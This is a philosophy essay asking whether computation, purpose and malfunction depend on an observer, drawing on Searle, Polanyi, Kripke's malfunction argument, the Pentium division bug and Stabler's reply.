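# Is Computation in the Eye of the Observer? Purpose, Malfunction and What a Machine Is For

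## What physics leaves open about a machine

Computation is a mathematical notion, but computers are physical objects. Philosophers who study computation ask what makes it true that an object is adding numbers, when a physicist would report only currents, heat and moving parts. Some answer that the object's own workings make it true. Others answer that people do, by designing the object, using it or reading its output, and that without people there would be currents but no adding. The same disagreement arises over purpose and malfunction. A stopped clock still obeys the laws of nature, yet it has failed at something, and it is hard to say what without mentioning what somebody wanted from it. Philosophers took up these questions in earnest in the second half of the twentieth century, after digital computers appeared, and they debate them for hearts and brains as well as machines.

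Suppose a physicist is given a pocket calculator but has never met its makers or anyone like them. She can find out everything physical about it, including the voltage at every point in the circuit, the laws by which one pattern of voltages leads to the next, and which dark bars will appear on the display after any sequence of key presses. This gives her a physical description, which is an account of the calculator in the vocabulary of physics and chemistry alone. She does not know our numerals or what the makers wanted. There are four questions that her description does not obviously answer.

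1. What do the calculator's states mean? Three dark bars on the display stand for the number seven, to us.
2. Which states count as the same symbol? The voltage on a wire is 4.9 at one moment and 5.1 at another, and the makers treated both as a "1". Philosophers use the word "syntax" for this sorting of physical states into symbol types, together with the rules for manipulating the symbols, apart from what they mean.
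3. What is the calculator for? It does sums, but it also holds down paper and slightly warms the hand.
4. Is it working properly? If someone presses the keys for 2 + 2 and the display shows a 5, the physicist can trace the cause to a crack in the circuit. She could have traced the cause of a 4 in just the same way.

A philosopher need not give all four questions the same kind of answer. Something is observer-relative if it holds only in relation to someone who designs, uses or interprets the thing. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) gives the example of explorers who find chair-shaped objects in nature. They might sit on them, but nothing functions as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one. Meaning is the easiest of the four to call observer-relative, since few people think the calculator's three dark bars mean seven by themselves. Whether the calculator has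 symbols at all is a separate question. Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling characters he cannot read, concerned meaning and assumed that the symbols existed. Ten years later he argued that the symbols depend on an observer too, and remarked that he should have seen this sooner. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (Endicott 1996), a critical reply to the later argument, begins by separating the claim about meaning from the claim about symbols. Someone could also hold that a machine's purpose depends on an observer even though its symbols do not.

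### Mappings and implementation

Abstract computation belongs to mathematics. A procedure for adding two numbers by carrying, for example, has no weight or temperature, and the theorems about it would hold even if nobody had ever built an adding machine. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it performs. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) uses the step of carrying one as an example. An old mechanical adder carries one by turning a gear and an electronic adder does it by sending a pulse, so carrying one cannot be the same thing as either.

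Accounts of implementation usually start from a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states to computational states. For a single wire in the calculator it could be this:

| Voltage on the wire | Symbol |
|---|---|
| near 0 volts | 0 |
| near 5 volts | 1 |

The engineers could instead have made the higher voltage the 0 and the lower voltage the 1. Searle cites an example from the philosopher Ned Block in which 4 volts is the 1 and 7 volts is the 0, and Block calls the assignment conventional. But this choice does not change how the circuit behaves. Ma and Kanai (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that engineers also decide where a "high" voltage begins, but once they have decided, the device alone determines whether a given voltage opens the next gate or changes a stored value.

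A computation is a series of steps, so a mapping also has to preserve the order of the states. A finite-state automaton is a simple abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a table that lists which state follows which. A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, Locked and Unlocked, and a passenger can either drop in a coin or push the arm.

| Present state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
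| Locked | coin | Unlocked |
| Locked | push | Locked |
| Unlocked | coin | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | push | Locked |

Those four rows are the whole automaton, and they contain nothing about steel, springs or fares. To connect them with the object in the station, an engineer maps "bolt across" to Locked and "bolt drawn back" to Unlocked, and checks that the bolt moves as the table specifies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the general form of this check, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s and is now called the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system S performs a computation C if and only if two conditions hold. First, there is a mapping from the physical states of S to the states that C defines. Second, the physical changes mirror the computational ones, so if C has a step from state s1 to state s2,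 S goes from any physical state that maps to s1 into one that maps to s2. A bolt can sit at uncountably many positions and the table has only two states, so the mapping has to group many physical states together. Which states count as the same symbol depends on how the mapping groups them.

Both conditions are very easy to meet. In an example from the same entry, a rock lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A two-state automaton that flips at every step goes through the same sequence, so on the simple mapping account the rock has implemented that automaton. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. To avoid such results, most later theories restrict which mappings count. Some base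 the restriction on what causes what inside the object, some on what its states represent, and some on the functions of its parts.

### Activity and purpose

What the calculator is for and whether it is working both depend on what we mean by "function", which has two senses. Burgess finds both in the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines a function as "an activity or purpose natural to or intended for a person or thing". The function of a thing or part can be the activity it in fact performs, or the purpose it is supposed to serve and can therefore fail to serve.

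Burgess's test case is the heart. The natural heart and the Jarvik artificial heart both pump blood, so pumping is a function of both in the sense of activity. Although Searle treats computation as observer-relative, he counts the natural heart's pumping as a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to use the word "pump". Pumping is also the artificial heart's purpose, because its inventor built it to pump. If a god designed the natural heart, pumping may well be one of its purposes too. If natural selection produced it, then in Burgess's view it has no purpose, because there was no agent to have one in mind. He thinks there is nothing more to explain than that animals that moved fluids round their bodies efficiently tended to survive and reproduce. Other philosophers reject the inference that a heart produced by natural selection has no purpose.

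People easily slip from one sense to the other. Burgess complains that introductions to the philosophy of mind start by discussing what brains do and then use analogies with computers, pumps and in one case mousetraps, all of which people made for a purpose. He reads the logician Saul Kripke's criticism of such theories as an extended commentary on that slip.

A device malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so malfunction depends on purpose. If a turnstile's bolt rusts in place, the arm stays locked when a passenger drops in a coin. As activity alone, this is not a fault, because the turnstile still implements an automaton, one in which every input leads back to Locked. It counts as broken only when someone judges it against the earlier table. A table used this way is a specification, a statement of what a device must do.

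The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, says that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. He contrasts specifications with models, which may contain exactly the same information. If an inspector drew up the turnstile table to describe what she saw, and the turnstile does something else, she corrects the table. If the transit company drew it up as a specification, the company sends someone to fix the turnstile. Whether the four rows are a specification therefore depends on how people treat them, not on what is written in them.

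A specification is in turn judged by what somebody wanted. In the encyclopedia's example, the intention is to have a phone app that filters out calls from call centres. The developers turn this into requirements: the app must keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, and block any call from a number on it. An app could meet all these requirements and still let half the nuisance calls through because the list was poor, and then the specification would need correcting. Calling the calculator faulty also depends on a specification, and so on what its makers wanted. The physicist has no access to those makers. Unless a god made it, a natural heart or brain has no makers, so nobody wrote a specification for it.

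### Why minds come into it

The dispute became central to the philosophy of mind because of functionalism, the doctrine that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its role in a larger system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces an early form of the doctrine to Putnam. In this form, a creature with a mind has a table much like the turnstile's, though vastly longer, that gives the next state and the output for each combination of current state and input. The creature's mental states are the states in the table. Putnam usually preferred a version in which the table gives probabilities for the next state.

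Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind or being conscious. On this view, it makes no difference whether neurons or silicon chips perform the computation.

If that view is true, and which computation an object performs depends on an observer, then whether the object is in pain also depends on an observer. That is very hard to believe, because pain hurts whether or not anyone interprets it. The account may also be circular, since an observer who interprets things presumably has a mind, which needs explaining too. Computational functionalists therefore have a strong reason to show that objects perform their computations without an observer's help, and their opponents have an equally strong reason to show otherwise.

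Much of the recent writing is about artificial intelligence. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper on Google DeepMind's site, Lerchner (2026) describes computational functionalism as the dominant view in debates over whether AI systems could be conscious, and argues against it on the ground that symbolic computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" of physical events. The dispute also affects several scientific theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists global workspace theory and higher-order thought theory among those that can be read as claims about computation, and on that reading a computer with the right pattern of processing would be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) treats the truth of computational functionalism and the consciousness of digital machines as separate questions. Someone might accept the doctrine but deny that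 computers with today's kind of architecture could perform the right computation, or reject it but think a digital machine could be conscious because of hardware features that do not quite count as computational.

The main positions differ on where the answers to the four questions come from. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, held that a machine's working principles come from its designers, and that we cannot tell a working machine from a broken one by physics and chemistry alone. Kripke argued that malfunction is not a physical property of an object, because it depends on which program the object is supposed to be running. Searle held that symbols and purposes exist only relative to the people who assign them. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) agree with Searle that computation depends on an observer, and tie consciousness to the self-organising, metabolic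 processes of a physical system.

On the other side, David Chalmers and others hold that an object's causal structure, including how it would have behaved in other circumstances, settles what it computes. Gualtiero Piccinini and other defenders of the mechanistic account define a computer as a mechanism whose parts have the function of computing, so a faulty computer miscomputes when it gives the wrong answer. Another group holds that natural selection, or the way an organism keeps itself going, gives organs real purposes without a designer. Daniel Dennett accepted that a machine's purposes are a matter of interpretation, but said the same of the purposes of the people who build and use it.

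## Polanyi: physics cannot tell a working machine from a broken one

Polanyi took his idea of a machine from patents. According to Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, he co-owned several and contributed to others, including one for the krypton lamp. He set out his argument about machines in *Rules of Rightness*, a lecture he gave in Chicago in February 1954, and reused parts of it in his main book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958).

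### The operational principle

Suppose an inventor patents the pendulum clock. The patent lists the parts and explains how they work together: weights drive the clock, a pendulum controls its speed by releasing the mechanism at regular intervals, and hands show the time. Polanyi calls this the clock's operational principle. It leaves out the type of metal and the size unless they affect how the clock works, because the inventor wants the patent to cover every clock that works this way. Polanyi compares the principle to a rule of algebra, which holds for any numbers.

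The principle describes only how the machine succeeds. A patent for a steam engine contains nothing about burst boilers, yet we can call a burst boiler a failure only because it departs from the principle. To find out why it burst, we ask someone who knows about strain and corrosion.

This might suggest that the physicist understands the machine better than the inventor does, since she can explain both the running and the breakdown. Polanyi thinks this is exactly why her explanation falls short. He imagines a piece of machinery whose purpose nobody knows. A scientist who mapped it atom by atom would be in the same position as the physicist with the calculator: she could predict everything it would do, but not say which events were its proper operation and which a disastrous breakdown. In steps, the argument is:

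1. What makes something a machine of a certain kind is its operational principle, which describes how its parts achieve a purpose.
2. The machine works when it acts in accordance with that principle, and is broken when it cannot.
3. The laws of physics and chemistry hold equally in both cases.
4. So those laws can explain why the boiler burst, but they do not make the bursting a failure.

Polanyi calls operational principles and other rules of this sort "rules of rightness". They include the rules of logic, law and ethics, and the command on a "No Trespassers" sign. We explain success under such rules by reasons and failure by causes. A judge justifies a sound verdict by legal reasons, but if the verdict was a blunder we look for a cause, such as personal bias. Similarly, we give a reason why the clock has a pendulum and a cause for its having stopped. Polanyi says that somebody must uphold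 each of these rules. He thinks a machine's purpose exists only if some person has that purpose, so he counts the person as part of the machine's context.

Polanyi thinks physics is relevant to whether machines work. In 1663 the Marquis of Worcester described a wheel that was supposed to turn for ever, driven by weights on its rim. The conservation of energy rules this out, so a physicist can show that the wheel will never do what the Marquis wanted, but only if she first knows what that was.

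### How much the unknown machine shows

The story of the unknown machine could show only that it is hard to find out what a machine is for. Someone who had seen other clocks might look at the gears and the pendulum and guess correctly. Polanyi allows for this and says the physical data become useful once we have guessed the machine's purpose. But the guess relies on knowing the sorts of things people want. His stronger claim is that, apart from people, there is no fact about what the machine is for.

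Agler, in *What Engineers Can Do but Physicists Can't*, defends the stronger claim with two objects made of the same physical and chemical particulars. People invented and use the first, while the second came together by chance in a world without intelligent life. A physicist would find no difference between them, but only the first is a machine. That conclusion merely follows from how Polanyi defines "machine", but suppose a gear snaps in each object. The first has now broken down. The second has broken down too only if something about it makes the lost gear a failure, and I cannot see anything in its physics that would.

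Polanyi also held that no physical description can pick out a whole class of machines, such as pendulum clocks, because people can build them in endless sizes and materials. Margitay, in *Polanyi's Ontology from Inside*, replies that engineers do define some devices physically. An industrial standard gives the dimensions and composition of a wrench or a pipe fitting, and an inspector can check these without knowing what the part is for. This is a fair objection to Polanyi's claim about classes, but it is weaker against his claim that physics cannot tell a working machine from a broken one, since Margitay himself says that standards define things by convention. An inspector can measure that a fitting is a millimetre too wide, but the extra millimetre is a defect because engineers agreed on the width.

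A more serious reply is that the purpose may appear in a physical description enlarged to include the makers' brains, their drawings and the patent office. Polanyi would answer that the brains raise the same problem, because a causal account of thinking covers valid and invalid inferences alike and so gives no grounds for calling any of them valid. This answer is much more contestable than the point about boilers. A functionalist will say that a full enough account of the makers' brains does include what they intended. If so, a clock's purpose still depends on people, but those people are part of the physical world.

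### Dual control

Polanyi gave a second argument in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968), published in *Science*. It is based on boundary conditions, a term he borrowed from physics for the circumstances within which the laws operate. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, the laws of mechanics governed the rolling but did not determine the angle of the slope, which Galileo chose. Polanyi sees a machine's structure as the same kind of condition. The laws of nature govern the steel and the steam, and the engineer's design restricts what those laws can bring about. He calls this "dual control". If the machine breaks, the forces in it continue to operate, but without the restriction.

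Polanyi distinguishes two types of boundary by what we are interested in. A chemist watching a reaction in a test tube is interested in the reaction, and the glass only contains it. In chess, we are interested in the boundary itself, which is the player's strategy restricting the moves that the rules allow. Machines are like chess in this respect, because we care about what the structure does with the forces inside it.

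Polanyi's other main example is the printed page. The order of the words can carry a message because the chemistry of the page does not determine that order. If chemical forces always pulled the letters into one arrangement, as they do the atoms in a crystal, their order could not carry a message. He makes the same point about the sequence of bases in DNA. He concludes that machines and living things cannot be reduced to the laws of physics and chemistry.

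But the laws of physics alone don't fix the details of much else either, such as the location of a valley that directs a river. Polanyi concedes that geology, geography and astronomy are full of boundary conditions set by the history of the universe, but he classes these with the test tube and denies that they involve dual control. Yet he also says that the two types of boundary condition differ in where our interest lies, and that we can sometimes turn one into the other by shifting our attention. A geographer who became interested in what the valley does to the river would not thereby make the valley irreducible to physics.

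Margitay uses the solar system to argue the point. Physics accounts for the later positions and motions of the planets, given the laws and the earlier ones, and Polanyi doesn't claim that any higher principle is at work. The parts of a watch are physical bodies too, so why should physics account for the planets and not for the gears? If the laws and the earlier physical state account for where every gear goes, the design has nothing left to determine. Héder (2013), in *Emergent Knowledge and Its Challenge to Reductionist Thought*, thinks that Margitay's treatment of machines rests on unfounded assumptions about physics and technical design. Polanyi insisted that the higher principles never interfere with the laws. That avoids a conflict with physics, but then the design seems to be just a fact about how people arranged the metal. It is irreducible to the laws only in the sense that the position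 of the valley is.

In any case, dual control does not help to distinguish working machines from broken ones. The laws of physics do not determine a boiler's shape, whether the boiler is sound or burst, so both shapes are boundary conditions. We need the operational principle to say which shape is wrong. The 1954 argument therefore does not depend on the 1968 argument, and Margitay's objection does not refute it. Someone can accept that physics predicts the movement of every gear and still deny that it determines which movements are faults.

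### Organisms

Polanyi wanted his conclusion to cover living things. He says an organ serves the life of the organism much as a machine serves its user, and that a physiologist finds an organ puzzling until she discovers what good it does. He also describes DNA as a blueprint for the growing body. But engineers draw blueprints, and nobody designed a frog's DNA. Polanyi's own account also requires a machine's purpose to belong to a person. He considers natural selection irrelevant because, he argues, DNA can work as a code only if chemistry does not determine the order of its bases, however that order came about. This may explain how DNA can carry information, but it does not explain how a frog's heart can be supposed to do anything.

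Bronowski (1970), in *New Concepts in the Evolution of Complexity*, thought Polanyi's argument was a new version of the eighteenth-century argument from the watch to the watchmaker. In his view, Polanyi confuses the external function a watch is made to serve with the inner plan a living creature follows. That plan is the sequence of operations natural to the creature's species, and the history of how evolution assembled it step by step is enough to explain it.

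The philosopher Alicia Juarrero is more sympathetic to Polanyi. In *Downward Causation*, she agrees that a whole can restrict what its parts do, but objects that he relies on an outside agent to set the boundary conditions. One of her two examples of order that appears without a designer's plan is a pan of water heated evenly from below. Once the temperature difference between the bottom and the top is large enough, the water forms a pattern of rolling hexagonal cells, and the cells then restrict how each molecule moves. She groups this case with machines because the pan and the heat source still set the boundary conditions from outside.

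Juarrero's second case is autocatalysis, in which a reaction yields a product that the same reaction needs. In the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, several steps feed into one another in a loop, so more of the product leads to still more. Past a threshold, a small random fluctuation grows instead of dying away, and a chemical wave appears that alternates between blue and red. She argues that the loop itself creates the boundary conditions within which the wave forms, whereas an engineer shapes those of a boiler.

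I think this refutes the idea that boundary conditions of this kind need an external agent, though the chemicals still have to come from somewhere. Agler points out in *Emergence from Within and Without* that these reactions stop once certain ingredients run out.

Juarrero also makes a bolder claim. She says that a norm first appears, as "proto-normativity", when a cycle of three substances, A, B and C, comes to use a fourth, D, in place of C because D does C's job better. The example may not support this. A chemist could report that the cycle runs faster or lasts longer with D without implying that it was ever supposed to do either. Philosophers who base functions on self-maintenance have tried to explain how to get from what a system does to what it is supposed to do.

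Polanyi may have needed the correction less than Juarrero suggests. Agler traces his view of organisms to two experiments on embryos. Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other grew into half an embryo, as if each cell had a fixed task. Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, slightly smaller larva. Polanyi thought that fixed parts and self-regulation both played a role, and wrote that no new creative agent need enter a developing system. That sounds like an internal origin. But in other passages Agler finds, Polanyi describes the embryo as guided by a notion of success, which comes close to vitalism, the doctrine that life depends on something beyond physical processes. Polanyi does not explain how an organ gets a purpose when no person has one for it, but his argument about boilers and clocks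 does not depend on such an explanation.

### Manchester, 1949

Polanyi had already argued that computers need people to compute. On 27 October 1949 the philosopher Dorothy Emmet held a discussion on the mind and the computing machine at the University of Manchester, attended by Polanyi, Alan Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and others. Blum (2010) published Polanyi's prepared statement in *Michael Polanyi*. The minutes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine* by Turing and others, are a rough draft and often cryptic.

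Polanyi begins his statement by equating what computers can do with what anyone can do by following exact rules for handling symbols. He then appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. By reflecting on the proof, Polanyi says, we can see that such a statement is true, add it to the axioms, and repeat the process without end. He concludes that a mind can do this but a machine cannot.

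Newman replied that a definite rule produces these statements, so a machine can produce them too. An unknown reader had made a similar objection in the margin of Polanyi's typescript, saying that if we cannot formalise something in one language, we can formalise it in a second language that describes the first. Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's. Newman's reply seems right to me, because a person who adds the new axiom also has to trust that the old system was consistent, and Polanyi gives no reason why a machine could not proceed on the same assumption. Newman did not think that logic could settle the matter, and was more interested in whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

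Polanyi had another argument that does not depend on Gödel. In the minutes he insists on a "semantic function" that lies outside any formal system. He returned to it in "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics" (1951), which Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, describes as a three-page comment reworking the ideas of 1949. In the Chicago lecture he argues that a row of marks can be a proof only if someone recognises the same symbol each time it occurs, knows how to use it, and takes the formulas as asserting something. The result must also convince someone, because we call something a proof only if it succeeds in convincing. We could write down rules for recognising symbols or judging proofs, but someone would still have to understand and apply those rules.

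For Polanyi, a computer always stands between a mind and the things to which the mind refers. On this view, a computational description is inherently incomplete, and adding detail would not supply what is missing. Polanyi said this about forty years before Searle argued that a computer's symbols depend on an observer.

He went on to infer that a mind cannot be a machine, which is the weakest step in his argument. Even if every formal system needs a user, that user could still be a machine. In the lecture he states without argument that a mind, unlike a computer, needs no further mind to complete it, and someone who thinks that brains are computers would dispute this.

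Turing disputed something close to it at the meeting. When Polanyi said that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not, Turing answered that nobody had specified the mind yet, but that it did not follow that nobody could. Somebody had asked earlier whether you can "put a purpose into a machine", and Turing thought that trial and error could do it. Blum reports that Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who was there, later objected that a goal-seeking device has a purpose only because a human has programmed it in. A machine could carry out trial and error, but "error" is the kind of word Polanyi was interested in, and the minutes do not record where Turing thought the standard of error would come from.

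Turing also remarked that finding the programme inserted into even quite a simple machine would be impossible, and that we are in the same position with the brain. Polanyi's later argument about the unknown machine suggests a further difficulty, which is that an investigator might record every state the machine passes through and still not know whether an odd result was a fault or what the programmer wanted. Kripke later based his argument about computers on this difficulty.

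## Kripke: malfunction is not a physical property

Saul Kripke never published his argument about computers in full. He sketched it in a footnote about a page and a half long in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), then developed it in lectures in 1984, first at Duke University and then at a Wittgenstein conference in Austria. Burgess bases his account on a transcript of the Austrian lecture, in which Kripke emphasises that he is speaking for himself, not for Wittgenstein. Jeff Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, also drew on tape recordings of earlier versions. He admits in a later paper, *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), that outside direct quotations he did not separate Kripke's points from his own.

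### Why a machine's outputs are not enough

Suppose someone asks you what thirteen times fourteen is, and you say 182. A computational functionalist would say that you multiplied because your brain ran a program for multiplication. Kripke asked what makes something a program for multiplication rather than for something else.

A brain has limited storage, so Kripke thinks we should compare it to a finite-state automaton. No finite-state automaton can multiply numbers of every size, so the obvious answer, that a brain gives the product of any two numbers, doesn't fit the comparison. A finite-state automaton can add numbers of every size if it takes the digits one column at a time from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a one. In multiplication, the amount to store grows with the numbers.

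The functionalist might turn instead to the Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory, which can multiply any two numbers. Kripke says "Turing program" would be a better name, since it is not hardware. Any object that runs the program has limited memory, sometimes goes wrong and eventually stops for good. Its outputs therefore cover only part of the multiplication function, and they fit other functions equally well. One of these, which Burgess calls "nultiplication", gives the product when both numbers are below some enormous N, and zero otherwise. If nobody ever enters a number as large as N, a machine for multiplying and a machine for nultiplying will always give the same answers.

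It is natural to reply that a multiplying machine is one that would give the product every time if it did not malfunction or break down. Burgess considers Kripke's response to this the most important point in the lecture:

1. A machine malfunctions if and only if it is not doing what it is supposed to do.
2. What a computer is supposed to do depends on which program it is supposed to be running.
3. So "x is malfunctioning" is incomplete, and the full statement is "x is malfunctioning as an implementation of program y".
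4. Once we fill in y, the statement may well describe a physical fact about x. But the physical facts about x do not tell us which program to fill in.
5. So we cannot say which program x is running by appealing to what it would do if it did not malfunction.

Malfunction is like lateness. A train that arrives at 9.12 can be late by one timetable and early by another, and an engineer examining the train could not find out whether it was late. Buechner says the problem is circular because we have to idealise a machine's behaviour, ignoring its breakdowns, to know which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to know which events are breakdowns.

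We seldom notice the missing y because we know, or could find out, what the designers intended. Kripke points out in the 1982 book that a programmer might even want to make use of "the fact that wires melt or gears slip" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computer science). The same machine would then be malfunctioning for one person and working perfectly for another. A commenter on the philosopher Edward Feser's blog post about the argument gives the real example of a fuse, which engineers design to fail when the current is too high.

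In one of Kripke's examples, a machine falls from the sky in front of two designers, who disagree about what it computes. He holds that no physical fact about the machine makes either of them right. Polanyi had raised the same difficulty about whether an unknown machine is working, and Kripke extends it to which function a computer computes. He thinks a brain is like the fallen machine, because no human designed it, and even if a god did, we would need to know what the god intended.

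### An eight-bit adder

Ordinary machines raise the same problem as nultiplication, which can look like a philosopher's trick because nobody has a use for it. Suppose an adder takes two eight-digit binary numbers and returns an eight-digit binary answer. Eight binary digits are enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Someone enters 200 (11001000) and 100 (01100100). Their sum, 300, is 100101100 in binary, which has nine digits. The adder has no wire for the ninth, so it drops the 1 at the front and returns 00101100, or 44.

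If the adder is supposed to add, 44 is the wrong answer. But if it is supposed to add modulo 256, starting again from 0 after 255 as a clock starts again after 12, then 44 is right. If an engineer attaches a ninth wire and the machine returns 300, she has fixed it on the first reading and broken it on the second.

The answer also depends on the mapping. Programmers often let the patterns that begin with 1 stand for negative numbers, so that 11001000 means −56 instead of 200. Here is what the same adder does on the two mappings, if its purpose is ordinary addition:

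| Digits in | Digits out | Without negative numbers | With negative numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11001000 and 01100100 | 00101100 | 200 + 100 = 44, wrong | −56 + 100 = 44, right |
| 01100100 and 01100100 | 11001000 | 100 + 100 = 200, right | 100 + 100 = −56, wrong |

Burgess mentions that Kripke's formula strictly needs a third blank, for how we interpret the object as implementing the program. The table shows why, since even if everyone agrees that the machine is for addition, where it makes mistakes depends on the mapping.

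Several of Feser's readers objected that we could look inside the machine. One of them, a former programmer, thought that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could tell from its logic gates whether it was adding or "quadding". Quadding, Kripke's example from the 1982 book, means adding two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise answering 5. The former programmer has a point, because a circuit that quadds needs an extra part to detect numbers of 57 or more, and an inspector could see that our adder has no such part. She could also work out its response to all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs without running it. But she would learn only what it outputs, such as 44 for 200 and 100. Another reader remarked that inspection would show that a typical computer isn't adding at all, since its registers overflow in this way.

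Inspection therefore rules out more than Feser allows, but it reveals function only in the sense of what the machine does. The inspector could list all of a cracked adder's responses as accurately as a working one's.

### The Pentium that could not divide

In 1994 a number theorist, Professor Nicely, found that his computer, which had Intel's new Pentium processor, gave the wrong answer when it divided 1 by 824,633,702,441. Two other Pentium computers made the same mistake, while his older machines gave the right answer. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault by examining the chips under a microscope. The Pentium divided in steps, at each step taking the next digit of the answer from a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries that needed to be 2 were 0. About one in nine billion random divisions went wrong, usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Intel eventually replaced the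 chips for anyone who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

Nothing in these chips had broken. The same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time, because the transistors did what their arrangement made them do. Mathematicians could prove theorems about the mistakes. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gave a new proof that a divisor is at risk only if the fifth to tenth of its binary digits are all ones. The flawed Pentium computed a definite function that was almost the same as division. This was a real case of nultiplication, except that people came across numbers for which the two functions differ.

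The Pentium case helps separate breakdowns from design errors. A processor breaks down if, for example, a wire melts and the chip no longer matches its circuit design. The flawed Pentiums matched their circuit design, but the design did not meet the standard for computer arithmetic, which requires a result accurate to the last binary digit. In Kripke's terms, the chip was malfunctioning as an implementation of division, but not as an implementation of the circuit that Intel's engineers drew.

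Even the number of mistakes depends on the standard. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, the engineers used the wrong boundary line when they filled in the table, and so left out 16 entries. Eleven of these have no effect on any division. The chip therefore has 16 errors if the standard is the table the engineers should have drawn, but only five if the standard is correct division. Intel corrected the chip by putting a 2 in every unused cell. This made the table quite different from the one its engineers had intended, but no worse for division.

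Intel said that a script had dropped the entries while transferring the table to the chip. According to the 2024 analysis, the gaps follow the wrong boundary too neatly to be a copying error. Here the silicon is good evidence of what the engineers had in mind, but only because we already know that they were trying to build something that divides.

Kripke says that the designer's intention determines which program counts. The Pentium shows that this is too simple. Its designers intended both to build the circuit they drew and to build a chip that divides correctly, and did not know that they could not do both. The customers also had expectations. Buechner asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate its function, but leaves the question open. There can therefore be several answers to what one chip is supposed to do, even when we can ask everyone involved, though this does not make malfunction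 a physical property of the chip.

### When to change the machine and when to change the description

Raymond Turner's contrast between a specification and a description, which the turnstile table illustrated, explains how people put a program in the place of Kripke's y. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) applies the contrast to a program for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the program answers 3 for 12 and 18 instead of 6. A programmer who wrote it to conform to the mathematical definition would change the program. If we had found the program on a scrap of paper and guessed what it computes, the definition would be only our theory of the program, and we would drop the theory.

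People treated the Pentium in both ways at once. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, studied a list of failed divisions, worked out which division method the chip must be using, and built a simulation that reproduced its mistakes. The simulation was a theory, so Coe would have had to change it if its results hadn't matched the chip's. But Intel had to change the chip when its results didn't match the arithmetic standard, because the standard was a specification.

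Companies sometimes change the specification instead. Some of Intel's earlier 386 processors gave wrong answers in 32-bit multiplication at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. Intel sold these chips labelled for 16-bit software only. The label didn't change the silicon, but a chip that had been defective as a 32-bit processor was now acceptable as a 16-bit one. Intel had found out what the chips could do and then made that the standard. Turner describes a similar change in software development. The developers' account of what a client needs is at first a theory that can be wrong, but once everyone agrees on it, they use it to judge the software.

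If a designer's intention were only a state inside her head, we could ask what makes it an intention to add and not to quadd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes, following the philosopher David Pears, that the intention to use a definition as a specification shows in how people use it, for instance when they cite it to justify saying that a device works. On this view, sending back a faulty chip is part of having the standard. This makes intentions easier to observe, though a sceptic could still ask which standard people would apply to numbers that nobody has tried.

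### Stabler on computing a function

Edward Stabler, a computer scientist, attended one of Kripke's talks and thought that functionalists could escape the circle. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) he argued that the standard account of computing a function needs only a minor elaboration. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes his definition. In simpler words, a physical system computes a function f if and only if it meets two conditions:

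1. One mapping pairs sequences of the system's input states with the numbers for which f has a value, leaving none of those numbers out. Another mapping pairs its output sequences with values of f.
2. The laws of physics guarantee that, in certain circumstances, and if the system "satisfied conditions of normal operation" for long enough, each input sequence would lead to the output sequence for the correct value of f.

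Stabler's example is a wire. However many pulses of voltage go in at one end, the same number come out at the other, so the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. The example is well chosen because the pulses arrive one after another, so a larger number requires only more time, not a larger wire. A real wire will wear out, but the definition concerns what the wire would do if it kept operating normally.

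Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire cannot carry more than ten pulses, and that if more go in, none come out. Its behaviour then fits another function, which he calls "quidentity", that gives 0 for numbers above ten. Stabler would say that a wire operating normally would carry eleven pulses. But if the wire is a quidentity device, operating normally includes putting out none when eleven go in, and carrying eleven would be a fault. Following Buechner, Ramos-Díaz concludes that "normal operation" means operating as the function requires, and that Stabler has therefore assumed what he set out to prove.

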